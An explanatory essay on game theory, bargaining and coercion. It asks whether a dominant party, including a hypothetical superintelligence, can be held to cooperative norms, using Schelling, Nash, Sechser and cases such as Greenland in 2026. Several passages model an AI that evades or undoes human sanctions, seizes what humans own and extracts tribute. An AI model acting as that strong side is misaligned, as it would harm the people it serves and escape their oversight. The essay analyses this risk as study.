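# Can a far more powerful agent be held to cooperative norms when no one can credibly threaten it?

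## What makes a threat credible, and what does power do to it?

People, firms and states follow many rules of fair dealing at least partly because they would lose something by breaking them. A merchant who cheats loses customers, and a government that seizes foreign property may lose its own property abroad. Economists, political philosophers and international relations scholars have long asked what happens to such rules when one side is too strong to fear the other's reprisals. They have asked this about absolute rulers and great powers, and some now ask it about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task.

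A dispute between the United States and Denmark in 2026 had the same structure. In January, President Donald Trump wanted to annex Greenland, a self-governing island of about 56,000 people within the Kingdom of Denmark, by purchase or by force, according to a commentary from the think tank Brookings, *What follows President Trump's decision to step back from threatening to use force in Greenland?* (2026). "Nobody is going to fight the United States militarily over the future of Greenland," his deputy chief of staff, Stephen Miller, told CNN, as Axios reported in *Miller says no one would stop U.S. from seizing Greenland* (2026). PolitiFact quoted Ivo Daalder, US ambassador to NATO under Barack Obama, as saying that Denmark would not want "to enter a fight it cannot win". Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned instead that if the United States attacked another NATO country, "everything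 stops".

On 21 January Trump ruled out force. Within hours he dropped a threat of 10% tariffs on eight European allies, which had set off a mass sell-off in the markets the day before (Fortune, 2026). The three governments signed a defence agreement in September. Its preamble reaffirms Denmark's sovereignty and territorial integrity (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs). The agreement opens the way to more American bases in Greenland, and the Danish parliament approved it in November by 109 votes to 0 (ABC News, *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US*, 2026).

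We can only infer why Trump stepped back. Brookings credits the prospect of European economic countermeasures and the falling stock market, while Trump pointed to the framework of a deal. Neither cited Danish military strength. Denmark had fared worse against the United States during the First World War, when the US secretary of state, Robert Lansing, threatened to occupy the Danish West Indies. Denmark sold the islands for $25 million in gold under a treaty that the US Senate ratified in September 1916, and they became the US Virgin Islands.

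In such a dispute, the *dominant party* can impose its will with little loss to itself, and the *weaker party* cannot stop it. A *cooperative norm* is a rule of restraint or fair dealing, such as keeping promises or respecting property, that leaves everyone better off if everyone follows it. A norm binds a party *from outside* when breaking it would bring that party some loss. It binds *from inside* when the party cares about the norm itself, or about the people whom a breach would harm. A state that leaves an ally's land alone because it fears for the stock market is bound from outside, while one that does so because it believes taking the land is wrong is bound from inside. The two may look the same to an onlooker until breaking the norm would no longer bring a loss.

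The weaker party's *leverage* is whatever it can withhold from the other side or destroy, measured by what the other side would lose. Denmark had a good deal of leverage through Europe's trade but almost none through its own army. A threat to use leverage is *credible* if the party making it would have reason to carry it out when defied.

### A game with two moves

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two things that are both called threats. Someone who says he will fight if attacked may only be reporting what he would want to do anyway. Someone who says he will call a costly strike over a few cents an hour is announcing an act he would have no incentive to perform, before or after the event, in the hope that the prospect of mutual harm will deter the other side. Schelling argued that this second kind of threat fails unless the person making it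 can show that he would have a reason to act when the time came.

A short game turns this into arithmetic. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses it to study humans facing an AI, but it fits any strong and weak pair. The strong side moves first and either trades for something the weak side owns or simply takes it. If it takes, the weak side either lets the matter go or punishes. Suppose the payoffs are these:

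| What happens | Strong side gets | Weak side gets |
|---|---|---|
| The strong side trades | 5 | 5 |
| It takes, and the weak side lets it go | 8 | −4 |
| It takes, and the weak side punishes | −3 | −6 |

Game theorists solve this game by *backward induction*, working out what the last mover would do and then what the earlier mover would choose knowing that. Once the strong side has taken, the weak side gets −4 if it does nothing and −6 if it punishes, so it does nothing. The strong side foresees this and takes, because taking gives it 8 and not taking gives it 5. The weak side's ability to turn the strong side's 8 into −3 is therefore not a deterrent.

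A looser test, *Nash equilibrium*, would accept the empty threat. It requires only that neither player can gain by changing its own plan while the other's plan stays fixed. "The strong side trades, and the weak side would punish any theft" passes, because the strong side would do worse by taking and the weak side never has to carry out its threat. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Branislav Slantchev (2014) explains that the flaw arises because Nash equilibrium checks the plans only at the start of the game. Reinhard Selten's *subgame perfect equilibrium* fixes this by requiring each plan to be the best one at every later point as well, including points that play never reaches. The only outcome that passes this stricter test is that the strong side steals and the weak side doesn't punish it.

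If punishing left the weak side with −2 instead of −6, it would punish, because letting the theft go leaves it with −4. The strong side would then get −3 from stealing and 5 from trading, so it would trade, and no punishment would take place. Thompson's general condition is that a sanction is credible when imposing it leaves the side that imposes it better off than letting the theft go. This doesn't depend on how much the sanction hurts the strong side. Had the original punishment left the strong side with −300 instead of −3, the weak side would still have preferred −4 to −6.

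Critics of backward induction object that in longer games it requires a player to keep predicting rational moves from an opponent who has just made an irrational one. *Game Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this the paradox of backward induction. The problem does not arise in the two-move game, because the weak side moves last and has no further moves to predict, so the strong side needs only to know how the weak side ranks −4 and −6.

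The Stanford Encyclopedia stresses that payoffs can stand for anything a player cares about, so a constraint from inside, such as concern for the weak side, can be written into them. Suppose the strong side counts each unit of the weak side's welfare as worth *w* units of its own. Trading is then worth 5 + 5*w* to it and taking is worth 8 − 4*w*, so it trades without any threat whenever *w* is at least one third. But the encyclopedia also warns that someone who "solves" a game by quietly changing the payoffs is analyzing a different game, and adding this concern for the weak side does change them. Whether a given ruler or machine cares that much about the other side is a question of fact that the game cannot settle.

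### How threats against the strong fail

The original game shows one kind of failure, in which punishing a theft leaves the weak side worse off than tolerating it. Growing power makes this worse because a stronger party can retaliate harder, which lowers the weak side's payoff from punishing below −6. The stronger party can also keep each theft small. If punishing would leave the weak side at −6, it won't punish any single theft that leaves it better off than that, so a patient taker can steal repeatedly.

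The Greenland dispute suggests why some kinds of pressure don't have this credibility problem. Denmark would have knowingly hurt itself by ending its part in NATO, and Europe would have done the same by starting a trade war. The European Union had never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which would let it restrict American products. But the investors who sold their shares were protecting their own money, so nobody had to wonder whether they would go through with it.

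Even a punishment that is easy for the weak side to carry out can fail to deter. If the weak side's payoff from punishing stays at −2, it will certainly punish. But if the strong side gets 7.9 after punishment instead of −3, it will take anyway, because trading gives it only 5. To deter, the punishment must reduce the strong side's payoff by more than the 3 it gains by taking instead of trading, and power shrinks the damage that the weak side can do. Thompson's humans face an AI that can evade or undo any sanction, so they never sanction it, because doing so would leave them worse off and change nothing.

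*Avoiding the bullies* (2021) models how a convention can collapse across a population when some individuals become more powerful. Pairs of individuals meet, and each either fights ("hawk") or yields ("dove"). At first a shared convention settles who yields, because a fight is bad for both. The model then increases what the higher-ranked individual gets from a fight. Once that exceeds what it would get by yielding, at least one top-ranked individual does best by fighting whatever the opponent does, and such individuals stop following the convention. In the simulations the convention eventually collapses for everyone, including those who gained nothing from the change. This result assumes that individuals meet at random and can't avoid the bullies.

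A threat can also be worth carrying out, and painful, and still fail because the other side does not see it or does not believe it. The harder that side is to hurt, the more convincing it needs. Suppose that in the game where the weak side loses little by punishing, the strong side is unsure whether it will be punished and chooses whatever gives it the higher average payoff. If punishment leaves it with −3, it trades when it thinks the chance of punishment is at least 3 in 11, about 27%. If power has raised that −3 to 4, the chance must be at least 75%. At 5, even certain punishment only makes it indifferent, and above 5 it will not trade whatever it believes.

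Schelling pointed out that the target of a threat can defend itself by becoming unreachable, by appearing too obstinate to listen, or, best of all, by acting before anyone makes the threat. A dominant party can use these defences more easily because it can act quickly and ignore messages at less risk. It may also be able to hide what it takes, and the weaker party cannot punish a theft it never notices.

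### When the two sides meet again

So far the strong side has taken once and left, but most rulers and neighbours come back, so they have future gains to lose. Thompson gives the condition for that case. Grabbing everything yields *S* now and a smaller amount *s* in every later period, because less remains to take. Restraint yields *T* in every period. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff one period later is worth now, and is higher for a more patient party.

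Restraint is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Grabbing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

Take *S* = 10 and *T* = 6. The patience that restraint requires then depends on what the grabber can still get afterwards:

| Payoff in each period after the grab (*s*) | Lowest discount factor at which restraint pays |
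|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 5.9 | 0.98 |
| 6 | none |

In the bottom row the grabber gets 10 at once and then 6 a period for ever, while the restrained party gets 6 from the start. Grabbing therefore yields exactly 4 more, however patient the party is. The condition for restraint can be rewritten as [δ/(1 − δ)] × (*T* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, where *T* − *s* is what the strong side loses in each later period by having grabbed. Patience multiplies that loss, so even a small one can be enough, as in the row for 5.9, where losing a tenth of a unit per period restrains a very patient party. If the loss is zero, the left side is zero at any level of patience. What the strong side would lose afterwards therefore matters more than how patient it is, and an argument that some ruler or AI will behave well because it takes the long view is incomplete without an account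 of what that ruler or AI would lose.

In Thompson's models, the stronger party loses some of the weaker party's work. The humans move part of their production to a rival or, if they are trapped, produce less because they no longer expect to keep the proceeds. This is *dependence*, the part of leverage that comes from the other side needing what you supply. It avoids the first difficulty of the two-move game, that the victim must be willing to punish, because leaving or working less is already the victim's best option.

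This kind of restraint can still fall well short of fair dealing. When Thompson's strong party holds back, it taxes, taking a share in every period and giving nothing in return. It gains more from taxing than from honest trade, so it won't trade however patient it is.

Some theorists also doubt how much repetition achieves. In the usual test case, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains in any one round by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Under the standard test of credibility, subgame perfection, patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it. Mehmet Ismail's draft paper *Credible equilibrium* (2022) proposes a stricter test, which only cheating in every period passes, however patient the players are. This result matters most for penalties that one player must choose to inflict on another. It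 does not apply to Thompson's trapped humans, whose lower output follows from the theft itself.

Power changes the remaining term, *s*. The standard theorems on repeated games show that patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure if the other did its worst. A dominant party can secure a great deal even then, and the better it does without the weaker party's cooperation, the closer *s* comes to *T*. At *s* = 6 in the example, the stronger party loses nothing if the weaker one withholds its cooperation.

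## What does a bargain give a party that cannot threaten?

A much stronger party can usually do well alone but somewhat better with the weaker party's help, so it loses something if the weaker party withholds its cooperation. Bargaining theorists try to work out how much of the gain from cooperating each side gets.

### Dividing the gains

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the standard answer. He began with the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if the two fail to agree, and looked for a rule that would pick one deal out of all those they could make. He did the work as an undergraduate, before he knew that game theory existed, according to Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. His rule had to meet four conditions:

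- Changing the units in which a party measures its satisfaction does not change the deal.
- No other deal would make both parties better off.
- Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway changes nothing.
- If the two parties' positions are identical, so are their gains.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. The parties choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point,

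(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u* is what a party gets from the deal and *d* is what it gets without one.

We can start with the deal whose gains have the largest product, and rescale each party's units so that this deal gives each a gain of 1. No other deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a deal and the first one could have a product above 1. The possible deals therefore all fall within a larger, symmetrical set of deals whose gains add up to 2 at most. The parties would choose a gain of 1 each from the larger set, by the second and fourth conditions. The real set also contains that deal, so by the third condition they choose it there too.

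Where the parties can pay each other, and each values an extra dollar as much as the last, the rule gives both the same gain in money. Suppose a strong side could make 80 alone and a weak side 10, while together they could make 100. Cooperation adds 10, so each side gains 5, and they split the 100 into 85 and 15. The economist Eric Rasmusen's intuition for the even division is that whoever has the bigger share of the gain loses more from a breakdown and so has less incentive to be tough. If the strong side held out for 9 of the extra 10, it would lose 9 in a breakdown, while the weak side would lose 1.

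That even division depends on the fourth condition, which Nash defended by assuming equal skill at bargaining. A later version, which the economist Ehud Kalai published in 1977, drops the assumption and weights the gains by the strong side's bargaining power *p*, a number between 0 and 1. The parties then maximize

(*u*ₛ − *d*ₛ)^*p* × (*u*_w − *d*_w)^(1 − *p*),

with *s* for the strong side and *w* for the weak. When they bargain over money, the strong side gets the fraction *p* of the gain, so at *p* = 0.9 the split is 89 and 11. The philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, takes *p* to stand for advantages such as patience, commitment and speed of action. However lopsided *p* becomes, the weak side still gets at least 10, so a weak and clumsy bargainer loses nothing by having met a strong one.

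### When the strong side can make failure worse

This protection comes from an assumption in Nash's 1950 paper, which covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other without its consent. If talks fail, each party has what it would have had if the two had never met, its *no-interaction baseline*.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash stopped treating the disagreement point, the outcome if there is no deal, as given in advance. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, restate his theory as a two-stage game. Each party first commits to a threat, meaning what it will do if there is no deal. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the gains over that point by Nash's earlier rule.

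Suppose the strong side can hurt the weak side without hurting itself, so that the weak side would end up with −10 instead of 10 if there were no deal. The fallbacks of 80 and −10 add up to 70, so a deal is now worth 30 more than no deal, and each side gets 15 of that. The strong side ends with 95 and the weak side with 5. Nobody has carried out a threat, and both sides prefer this deal to no deal, but the weak side has only half of the 10 it would have had if left alone.

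Mohseni builds a model of humans and AI on this gap between the disagreement point and the baseline. Accepting a deal shows that a party prefers it to the disagreement point, but not that the deal beats the baseline. Denmark sold its West Indian islands under threat of occupation, so its signature on the treaty does not show that it gained from American interest in them.

The strong side's bargaining power hurts the weak side more once the weak side's fallback has worsened. At *p* = 0.9 the strong side would take 27 of the 30 gained. The weak side would be left with −7, so it would in effect be paying tribute. To return to its baseline of 10, it would need two thirds of the gain.

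If each side gets its fallback plus half of what remains of 100, the strong side's share is always 50 + (*d*ₛ − *d*_w)/2, so only the difference between the fallbacks matters. A threat that would lower its maker's fallback by *c* and the other side's by *h* therefore moves (*h* − *c*)/2 from the other side to its maker, and is worth making whenever *h* is greater than *c*. This also applies to the weak side. If it could lower the strong side's fallback by 12 while lowering its own by 2, it would recover 5 and end with 10, its baseline. If it had to lower its own fallback by 12 to lower the strong side's by 2, the threat would reduce its share.

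Nash assumed that the parties can bind themselves to their threats, so a threat can count even if a party would not want to carry it out. The strong side depends less on this assumption, because some of the harm it can do is profitable. Suppose it would seize the weak side's 10 if bargaining failed. The fallbacks become 90 and 0, and the split is again 95 and 5. This threat is credible without commitment, since the strong side would rather have 90 than 80.

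### Leaving the table

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled bargaining as two parties taking turns to propose a division, where whoever refuses an offer makes the next one. Each party discounts payoffs by a factor δ for every round of delay. Let *x* be the share that a proposer can expect to keep. A responder who refuses can expect *x* in the next round, which is worth δ*x* now, so it accepts any offer of at least δ*x*. The proposer therefore keeps *x* = 1 − δ*x*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9 the proposer keeps 53%, and the split approaches one half as δ approaches 1.

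This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, and in it the parties agree at once (restated in Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2011, *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining*). Differences in patience can make the split very unequal. If the strong side's discount factor is 0.99 and the weak side's is 0.9, the strong side gets more than 90% whoever goes first. A party that needs money soon is impatient in this sense, so poverty can weaken its bargaining position even against someone who threatens nothing.

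An *outside option* is the payoff a party can get by leaving the bargain for good. Economists had often used such payoffs as the disagreement point in Nash's formula. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argue from the strategic model that an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would otherwise leave and take it. In their experiment, this prediction performed well against the conventional one.

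The difference is large for a weak party. Suppose that the 80 and the 10 are what each side would get by leaving, and that neither earns anything while they talk. Two patient bargainers would split the 100 evenly, but the strong side would leave sooner than accept 50. The weak side has to offer it 80 and keeps 20. The weak side's own option of 10 plays no part, since 20 is better, and cutting it to −10 changes nothing. The two methods compare as follows (the strong side's share comes first):

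| If there is no deal, the strong side will | Fallbacks | Nash's rule | Outside-option rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the weak side alone | 80, 10 | 85, 15 | 80, 20 |
| hurt the weak side for no gain | 80, −10 | 95, 5 | 80, 20 |
| seize what the weak side has | 90, 0 | 95, 5 | 90, 10 |
| seize it and do as well without help | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |

In the right-hand column, cruelty that doesn't pay brings the strong side nothing, while a profitable seizure still counts in full.

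Which column applies depends on when the harm falls. Someone who says "agree, or I will hurt you after the talks collapse" only describes an outside option. A navy that blockades a port until the other side signs changes that side's income during the talks, which does move the split. In Abreu and Pearce's model, the parties affect each other's payoffs while they bargain and can sign a binding contract at any time. Each has a small chance of being a stubborn type that never lowers its demand. Ordinary bargainers gain by imitating such types, so the talks become a contest over who gives in first.

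In the example, suppose the strong side demands 95, the weak side demands 15, and the strong side keeps the weak side at −10 while they wait. By holding out, the weak side loses 15 a period, because conceding would give it 5 instead of −10. The strong side loses only 5, because conceding would give it 85 instead of 80. The weak side therefore yields almost at once. As the chance of real stubbornness shrinks towards zero, the payoffs in the model approach those of Nash's 1953 theory. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, add that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in such repeated play than in Nash's single round. A dominant party that can keep up the pressure at little loss to itself is therefore closer to the Nash column, while one that can only walk away is closer to the other column.

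### Refusing to reward threats

If threats work because people give in to them, perhaps the weak side should make it a policy not to. Suppose it vows to accept no less than the 15 it would get without threats. A strong side that believes this gets 85 by dropping its demand and only 80 by carrying out the threat, so it drops the demand. But if the strong side has already bound itself to carry out the threat when refused, the weak side gets 5 by giving in and −10 by keeping its vow.

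A milder policy is to refuse bad offers only some of the time, just often enough that the strong side does not gain by making them. Suppose the strong side demands 95 and falls back to 80 when refused. If the weak side accepts less than one time in three, the strong side gets less on average than the 85 it could have had. If the strong side makes the demand anyway, the weak side averages about −5 at that rate of refusal, against the 5 it would get by giving in. The policy therefore makes sense only if the strong side knows of it beforehand and adjusts.

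Other proposals change the division rule. In bargaining over money, Nash's threat theory gives the same answer as the *CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value*. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, part of a 2022 series of online posts, explains that this value depends on a contest in which each side tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. A side can therefore get a better deal by inventing a worse way to hurt the other.

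The series then proposes the *ROSE value*, short for "random-order surplus extraction". One side, chosen at random, moves first. It picks its action and pays the other side just enough to do what is best for the two together instead of for itself. Each side's value is its average over the two orders. In the simplest case, where the weak side can do nothing except pay, the strong side gets whatever its most profitable action would have earned it and the weak side keeps the rest. In the example, this reproduces the right-hand column of the table. Pure harm earns nothing because it lowers the total available by as much as it lowers what the victim could get by refusing, which leaves no extra gain to extract.

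The proof covers only harm that falls on the victim whatever it does, but most extortion is conditional. Suppose the weak side can farm its own land or work for the strong side. If the strong side threatens to burn the harvest only if the weak side refuses to work, farming becomes less attractive and the strong side can pay less for the work. Threatening to burn the harvest either way has no such effect. The proposal's author concedes that conditional threats still bring an advantage, though in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them and not to the damage they would do, and had no argument that agents would arrive at the ROSE value from more basic principles. A strong side that could get 95 under Nash's rule has no evident reason to settle for 80 unless it expects the weak side to refuse.

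Refusal no longer deters the strong side when it can profit by seizing what the weak side has. If it can seize the weak side's 10, it has 90 without any deal, which is more than the 85 that the weak side's policy would allow it. It therefore does better by demanding 95 than by accepting 85, even if the weak side is certain to refuse. The ROSE value gives the strong side 90, and the weak side keeps 10 only because its cooperation is still worth 10 to the strong side.

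In the last row of the table, that contribution is gone, because the strong side can take everything and make 100 with it alone. Nash's rule, the outside-option rule and the ROSE value all leave the weak side with nothing. A vow never to reward threats has no effect, because the strong side doesn't need to threaten. The philosopher David Gauthier's rule against bringing gains from force into a bargain would give the weak side its 10 back, but only if the strong side had some reason to follow that rule.

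## Can the weak make their threats count anyway?

In the two-move game, the weak side ends with −4 if it lets a theft go and −6 if it punishes, so nobody believes it will punish. Schelling argued that such a party can sometimes help itself by giving up its freedom to back down. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself.

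### Tying one's own hands

His example is a man who wants a house worth $20,000 to him. The man makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would leave him worse off than not buying, so a seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house.

The weak side in the two-move game could do something similar. Suppose the payoffs are in money, and the weak side deposits 3 with a third party who keeps the deposit if a theft goes unpunished. Letting a theft go would then leave the weak side with −7, while punishing it would still leave it with −6, so the weak side would punish. The strong side foresees that stealing will leave it with −3, and trades for 5 instead.

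Schelling also saw that the seller can get around such a bet by paying the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Likewise, the strong side can steal and then offer the weak side 1.5 not to punish. The weak side would end with −5.5 instead of −6, and the strong side would keep 6.5, more than the 5 it gets from trading. The deposit has to exceed 5 to rule this out, because at exactly 5 the strong side must pay 3 to avoid punishment, which is all it gains by stealing instead of trading.

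However large the deposit is, it only makes the punishment believable and doesn't make it more damaging. It therefore helps only a party whose punishment would hurt enough if carried out.

The strong side also has to know about the commitment before it acts, and it must not have made a commitment of its own. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first side to swear to a final offer wins, but if both swear to incompatible offers, there is no deal, and the side that can do well alone loses less. Some ways of committing come more easily to the powerful. A union that bargains with many firms can say that a concession to one would weaken it with the others, while a firm that deals only with that union cannot. A great power can point to more such dealings than a small state can.

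Small states can bind themselves by law to resist an attack. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, describes a 1949 Norwegian directive under which officers were to mobilize if the country was attacked, even without a government order, and to treat any order to stop as false. Every Swiss soldier received a similar order in 1940. Schelling thought the main purpose was probably discipline and morale, but an invader who knew of such orders could not hope to end the resistance by frightening the government.

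Gandhi's followers used their own bodies in the same way when they stopped trains by lying on the tracks. Once a train can stop more quickly than a person can get out of its way, only the driver can prevent a death. But if the driver doesn't mind killing the protesters, they can threaten him only with the trouble their deaths would cause him afterwards.

### Borrowing someone else's strength

A *tripwire* is a small force placed where an attacker cannot avoid it, so that an attack brings in a much larger force. In the 1960s, the United States kept about 7,000 soldiers in West Berlin, deep inside Soviet-controlled territory. They could not have held the city, but Schelling wrote that they could die in a way that would force Washington to respond. He thought this made West Berlin one of the most impregnable military outposts of modern times.

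A weaker ally can set up a tripwire on its own. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island they could hardly have left under fire. The United States had committed itself to defending Taiwan but might have preferred not to fight over Quemoy. Schelling thought Chiang's move probably left the United States no choice but to help if the Communists attacked.

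The attacker's best answer to a tripwire is to do something that does not trigger it. The Western powers had a clear commitment to their own sectors of Berlin and a vague one to the city as a whole. When the Berlin Wall went up, they interpreted their obligation as not requiring them to knock it down. Schelling suspected that the Soviets had expected this, since the Western powers were likely to use any loophole in their commitment.

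For a tripwire force to work, attacking it must also bring in someone the attacker fears. Danish soldiers in Greenland could serve as a tripwire against Russia, because an attack on them would bring in the United States. They could not do so against the United States, because the rest of NATO is weaker than it is. If no outside power is a match for the dominant party, a tripwire cannot trigger a response that party fears.

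### Leaving something to chance

Some threats are too terrible for anyone to carry out on purpose. A party can still raise the risk that events will get out of hand, which Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. For example, the West had never specified what it would do if the Soviets attacked West Berlin. Schelling thought its threat was to start a process that might end in a war neither side had chosen.

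A threat of this kind can favour the weaker side if it cares more about the outcome. Suppose the strong side has taken the goods and the two are in a standoff, with some chance of a catastrophe that would leave each side 100 worse off than if it had got its way. The strong side gets 8 if it keeps the goods and 5 if it gives them back and trades, so it will accept a risk of at most 3% to keep them. The weak side gets 5 if the goods come back and −4 if they don't, so it will accept a risk of up to 9%. If both know this, the strong side gives way.

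If the strong side's greater power reduces its loss from the same catastrophe to only 20, it will accept a risk of up to 15%, and the weak side gives way. So the weak side's greater stake in the goods helps it only while a catastrophe would also be bad for the strong side.

A threat can deter even when the two sides are not equally vulnerable. The Western powers stayed out of Hungary when the Soviet Union put down the 1956 uprising because the Soviet Union could do enough damage to make intervening not worth the risk. Schelling denied that they stayed out because they expected to suffer more than the Soviet Union in a war. The threat therefore has to be large compared with what the other side stands to gain, so small states do best when strong states want little from them.

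### Destroying what the strong want

A weak party that cannot hurt a strong one may still be able to destroy what the strong one wants. This is usually called *scorched earth*, after armies that burned crops and stores as they retreated. During the Second World War, Switzerland prepared to blow up the Alpine railway tunnels that carried traffic between Germany and Italy. Medieval merchants used a milder form of this when they took their trade away from rulers who robbed them.

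In the bargaining example, the strong side makes 80 alone, the weak side makes 10, and together they make 100. If the strong side can seize the weak side's goods and make 100 without its help, its fallback is 100 and the weak side gets nothing. Now suppose the weak side can burn its goods before they are seized. If talks fail, the strong side then has only its own 80 and the weak side has 0. A deal is worth 20 more than no deal, so Nash's rule gives the strong side 90 and the weak side 10, which is what the weak side would make alone.

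A party that is about to lose its goods anyway also loses nothing more by carrying out this threat to burn them, whereas punishing a thief usually requires a further sacrifice.

The strong side can get around a threat to burn the goods it wants. If the goods are worth 100 to it and it makes a final offer of 1, the weak side does better by accepting than by burning them, and the strong side keeps 99. It can also threaten to punish anyone who burns anything, or seize the goods before their owner has time to act. The threat is useless when the strong side wants something that no one can destroy, such as Greenland's position between North America and Russia, or when it wants the weak side out of the way.

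### Why weak states refuse

Weak states often turn down the demands of much stronger ones. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The political scientist Todd Sechser counted a threat as a success if the target complied in full, and 87 of them (41%) succeeded. Stronger states did worse than others:

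| State making the threat | Threats | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target did | 163 | 36% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 46% |

These are raw comparisons, and Sechser warns that they don't replace an analysis that controls for other differences between the cases. Strong states may demand more or choose the most stubborn targets. The data also leave out two situations in which strength matters a great deal. In one, a weak state gives way before anyone makes an explicit demand, so there is no threat to count. In the other, a strong state takes what it wants and then warns the victim to accept the loss, which Sechser excludes as an attempt to keep the new status quo.

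In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) attributes the pattern to the target's concern for its reputation. A state that gives in once may look like an easy victim, so it has a reason to refuse even a demand it could meet with little loss. A challenger that understood this could ask for less or offer something in return, and the target would accept. Sechser argues that military strength contributes to information problems that lead challengers to underestimate this concern and compensate their targets too little.

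Sechser later gave a second reason in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, which is that power leads a challenger to demand more. Two states dispute something worth 1. The challenger makes a demand, and if the target refuses, they fight a war in which the winner takes everything. The challenger wins with probability *p*, and fighting reduces the challenger's payoff by *c* and the target's by *t*. Refusing would leave the target with 1 − *p* − *t* on average, so it accepts any demand up to *p* + *t*. The challenger doesn't know whether the target is tough, with a low *t*, or soft, with a high one.

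A challenger with *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2 faces a target that may be tough or soft, and war would cost a tough target 0.1 and a soft one 0.2. Both types accept a demand of 0.6, but only the soft type accepts 0.7. The challenger does better with the larger demand if it thinks the chance of a tough target is below 25%. A stronger challenger, with *p* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.05, raises the cost of war to 0.15 for a tough target and 0.3 for a soft one. The safe demand is then 0.85 and the risky one is 1. This challenger takes the risk whenever it thinks the chance of a tough target is below about 43%. A stronger challenger's demands are therefore rejected more often, but it gains more on average.

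If the challenger may come back with another demand, a soft target has a reason to act tough. Refusing now means war, but it can persuade the challenger to ask for less next time. In the first example, suppose the second dispute is worth half as much as the first, after allowing for the chance that it never happens. A soft target that would have accepted a demand of 0.7 in a single dispute will now accept at most 0.65.

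This account implies that states should give in more readily to a challenger that is unlikely to make further demands. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, tested this on more than 200 threats and found that challengers with a limited ability to make new demands succeeded more often. Great power can therefore make threats less effective, because the target has less reason to believe that the first demand will be the last.

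Finland's experience in 1939 illustrates all of this. Stalin wanted Finnish territory to protect Leningrad from a German attack. His demands included a naval base at Hankö, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in the war. After more than three months of fighting, Finland sued for peace and gave up more land than Stalin had first asked for.

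Finland's resistance increased Soviet losses but did not stop the Soviet Union from taking its land. Sechser's figures have the same limitation as evidence about cooperative norms, because a failed threat is often followed by war. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the American-led coalition drove its army out after six weeks of combat. A weak state willing to suffer can deny a strong one an easy victory, which is sometimes enough to make the strong one reconsider. But the Soviet Union was not fully dominant, since it suffered heavy losses. A power that could have taken the same land without losses would have had less reason to care whether Finland refused.

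### When threats are too cheap

The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain has a different explanation of why strong states fail to get their way. In her 2016 book *Cheap Threats*, which Sechser reviews in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, she argues that a target learns something from a threat only if making it involves some burden or risk. A state that doesn't much care about the issue won't accept that burden, so accepting it shows that a state is serious. Since the later Cold War, the United States has made force less of a burden on itself by using volunteer soldiers, contractors, drones, allies and borrowed money. She concludes that its threats no longer show that it is determined to win.

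Her figures show that American threats succeeded in 55% of cases during the Cold War and in 25% afterwards. Sechser points out that these percentages come from only 19 cases, and that a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. He also disputes three of the Cold War successes:

- In 1953, Chamberlain holds, a secret nuclear threat made China accept American terms in Korea. No evidence shows that the threat ever reached the Chinese.
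- In 1970, American ships sailed to the Mediterranean while Syrian tanks were invading Jordan. Sechser credits the Syrian retreat to mechanical breakdowns and fierce Jordanian resistance.
- In 1972, North Vietnam signed a peace agreement after heavy American bombing. It had accepted virtually the same terms three months earlier.

If these three cases count as failures, the Cold War success rate falls to 27%, almost the same as the later one.

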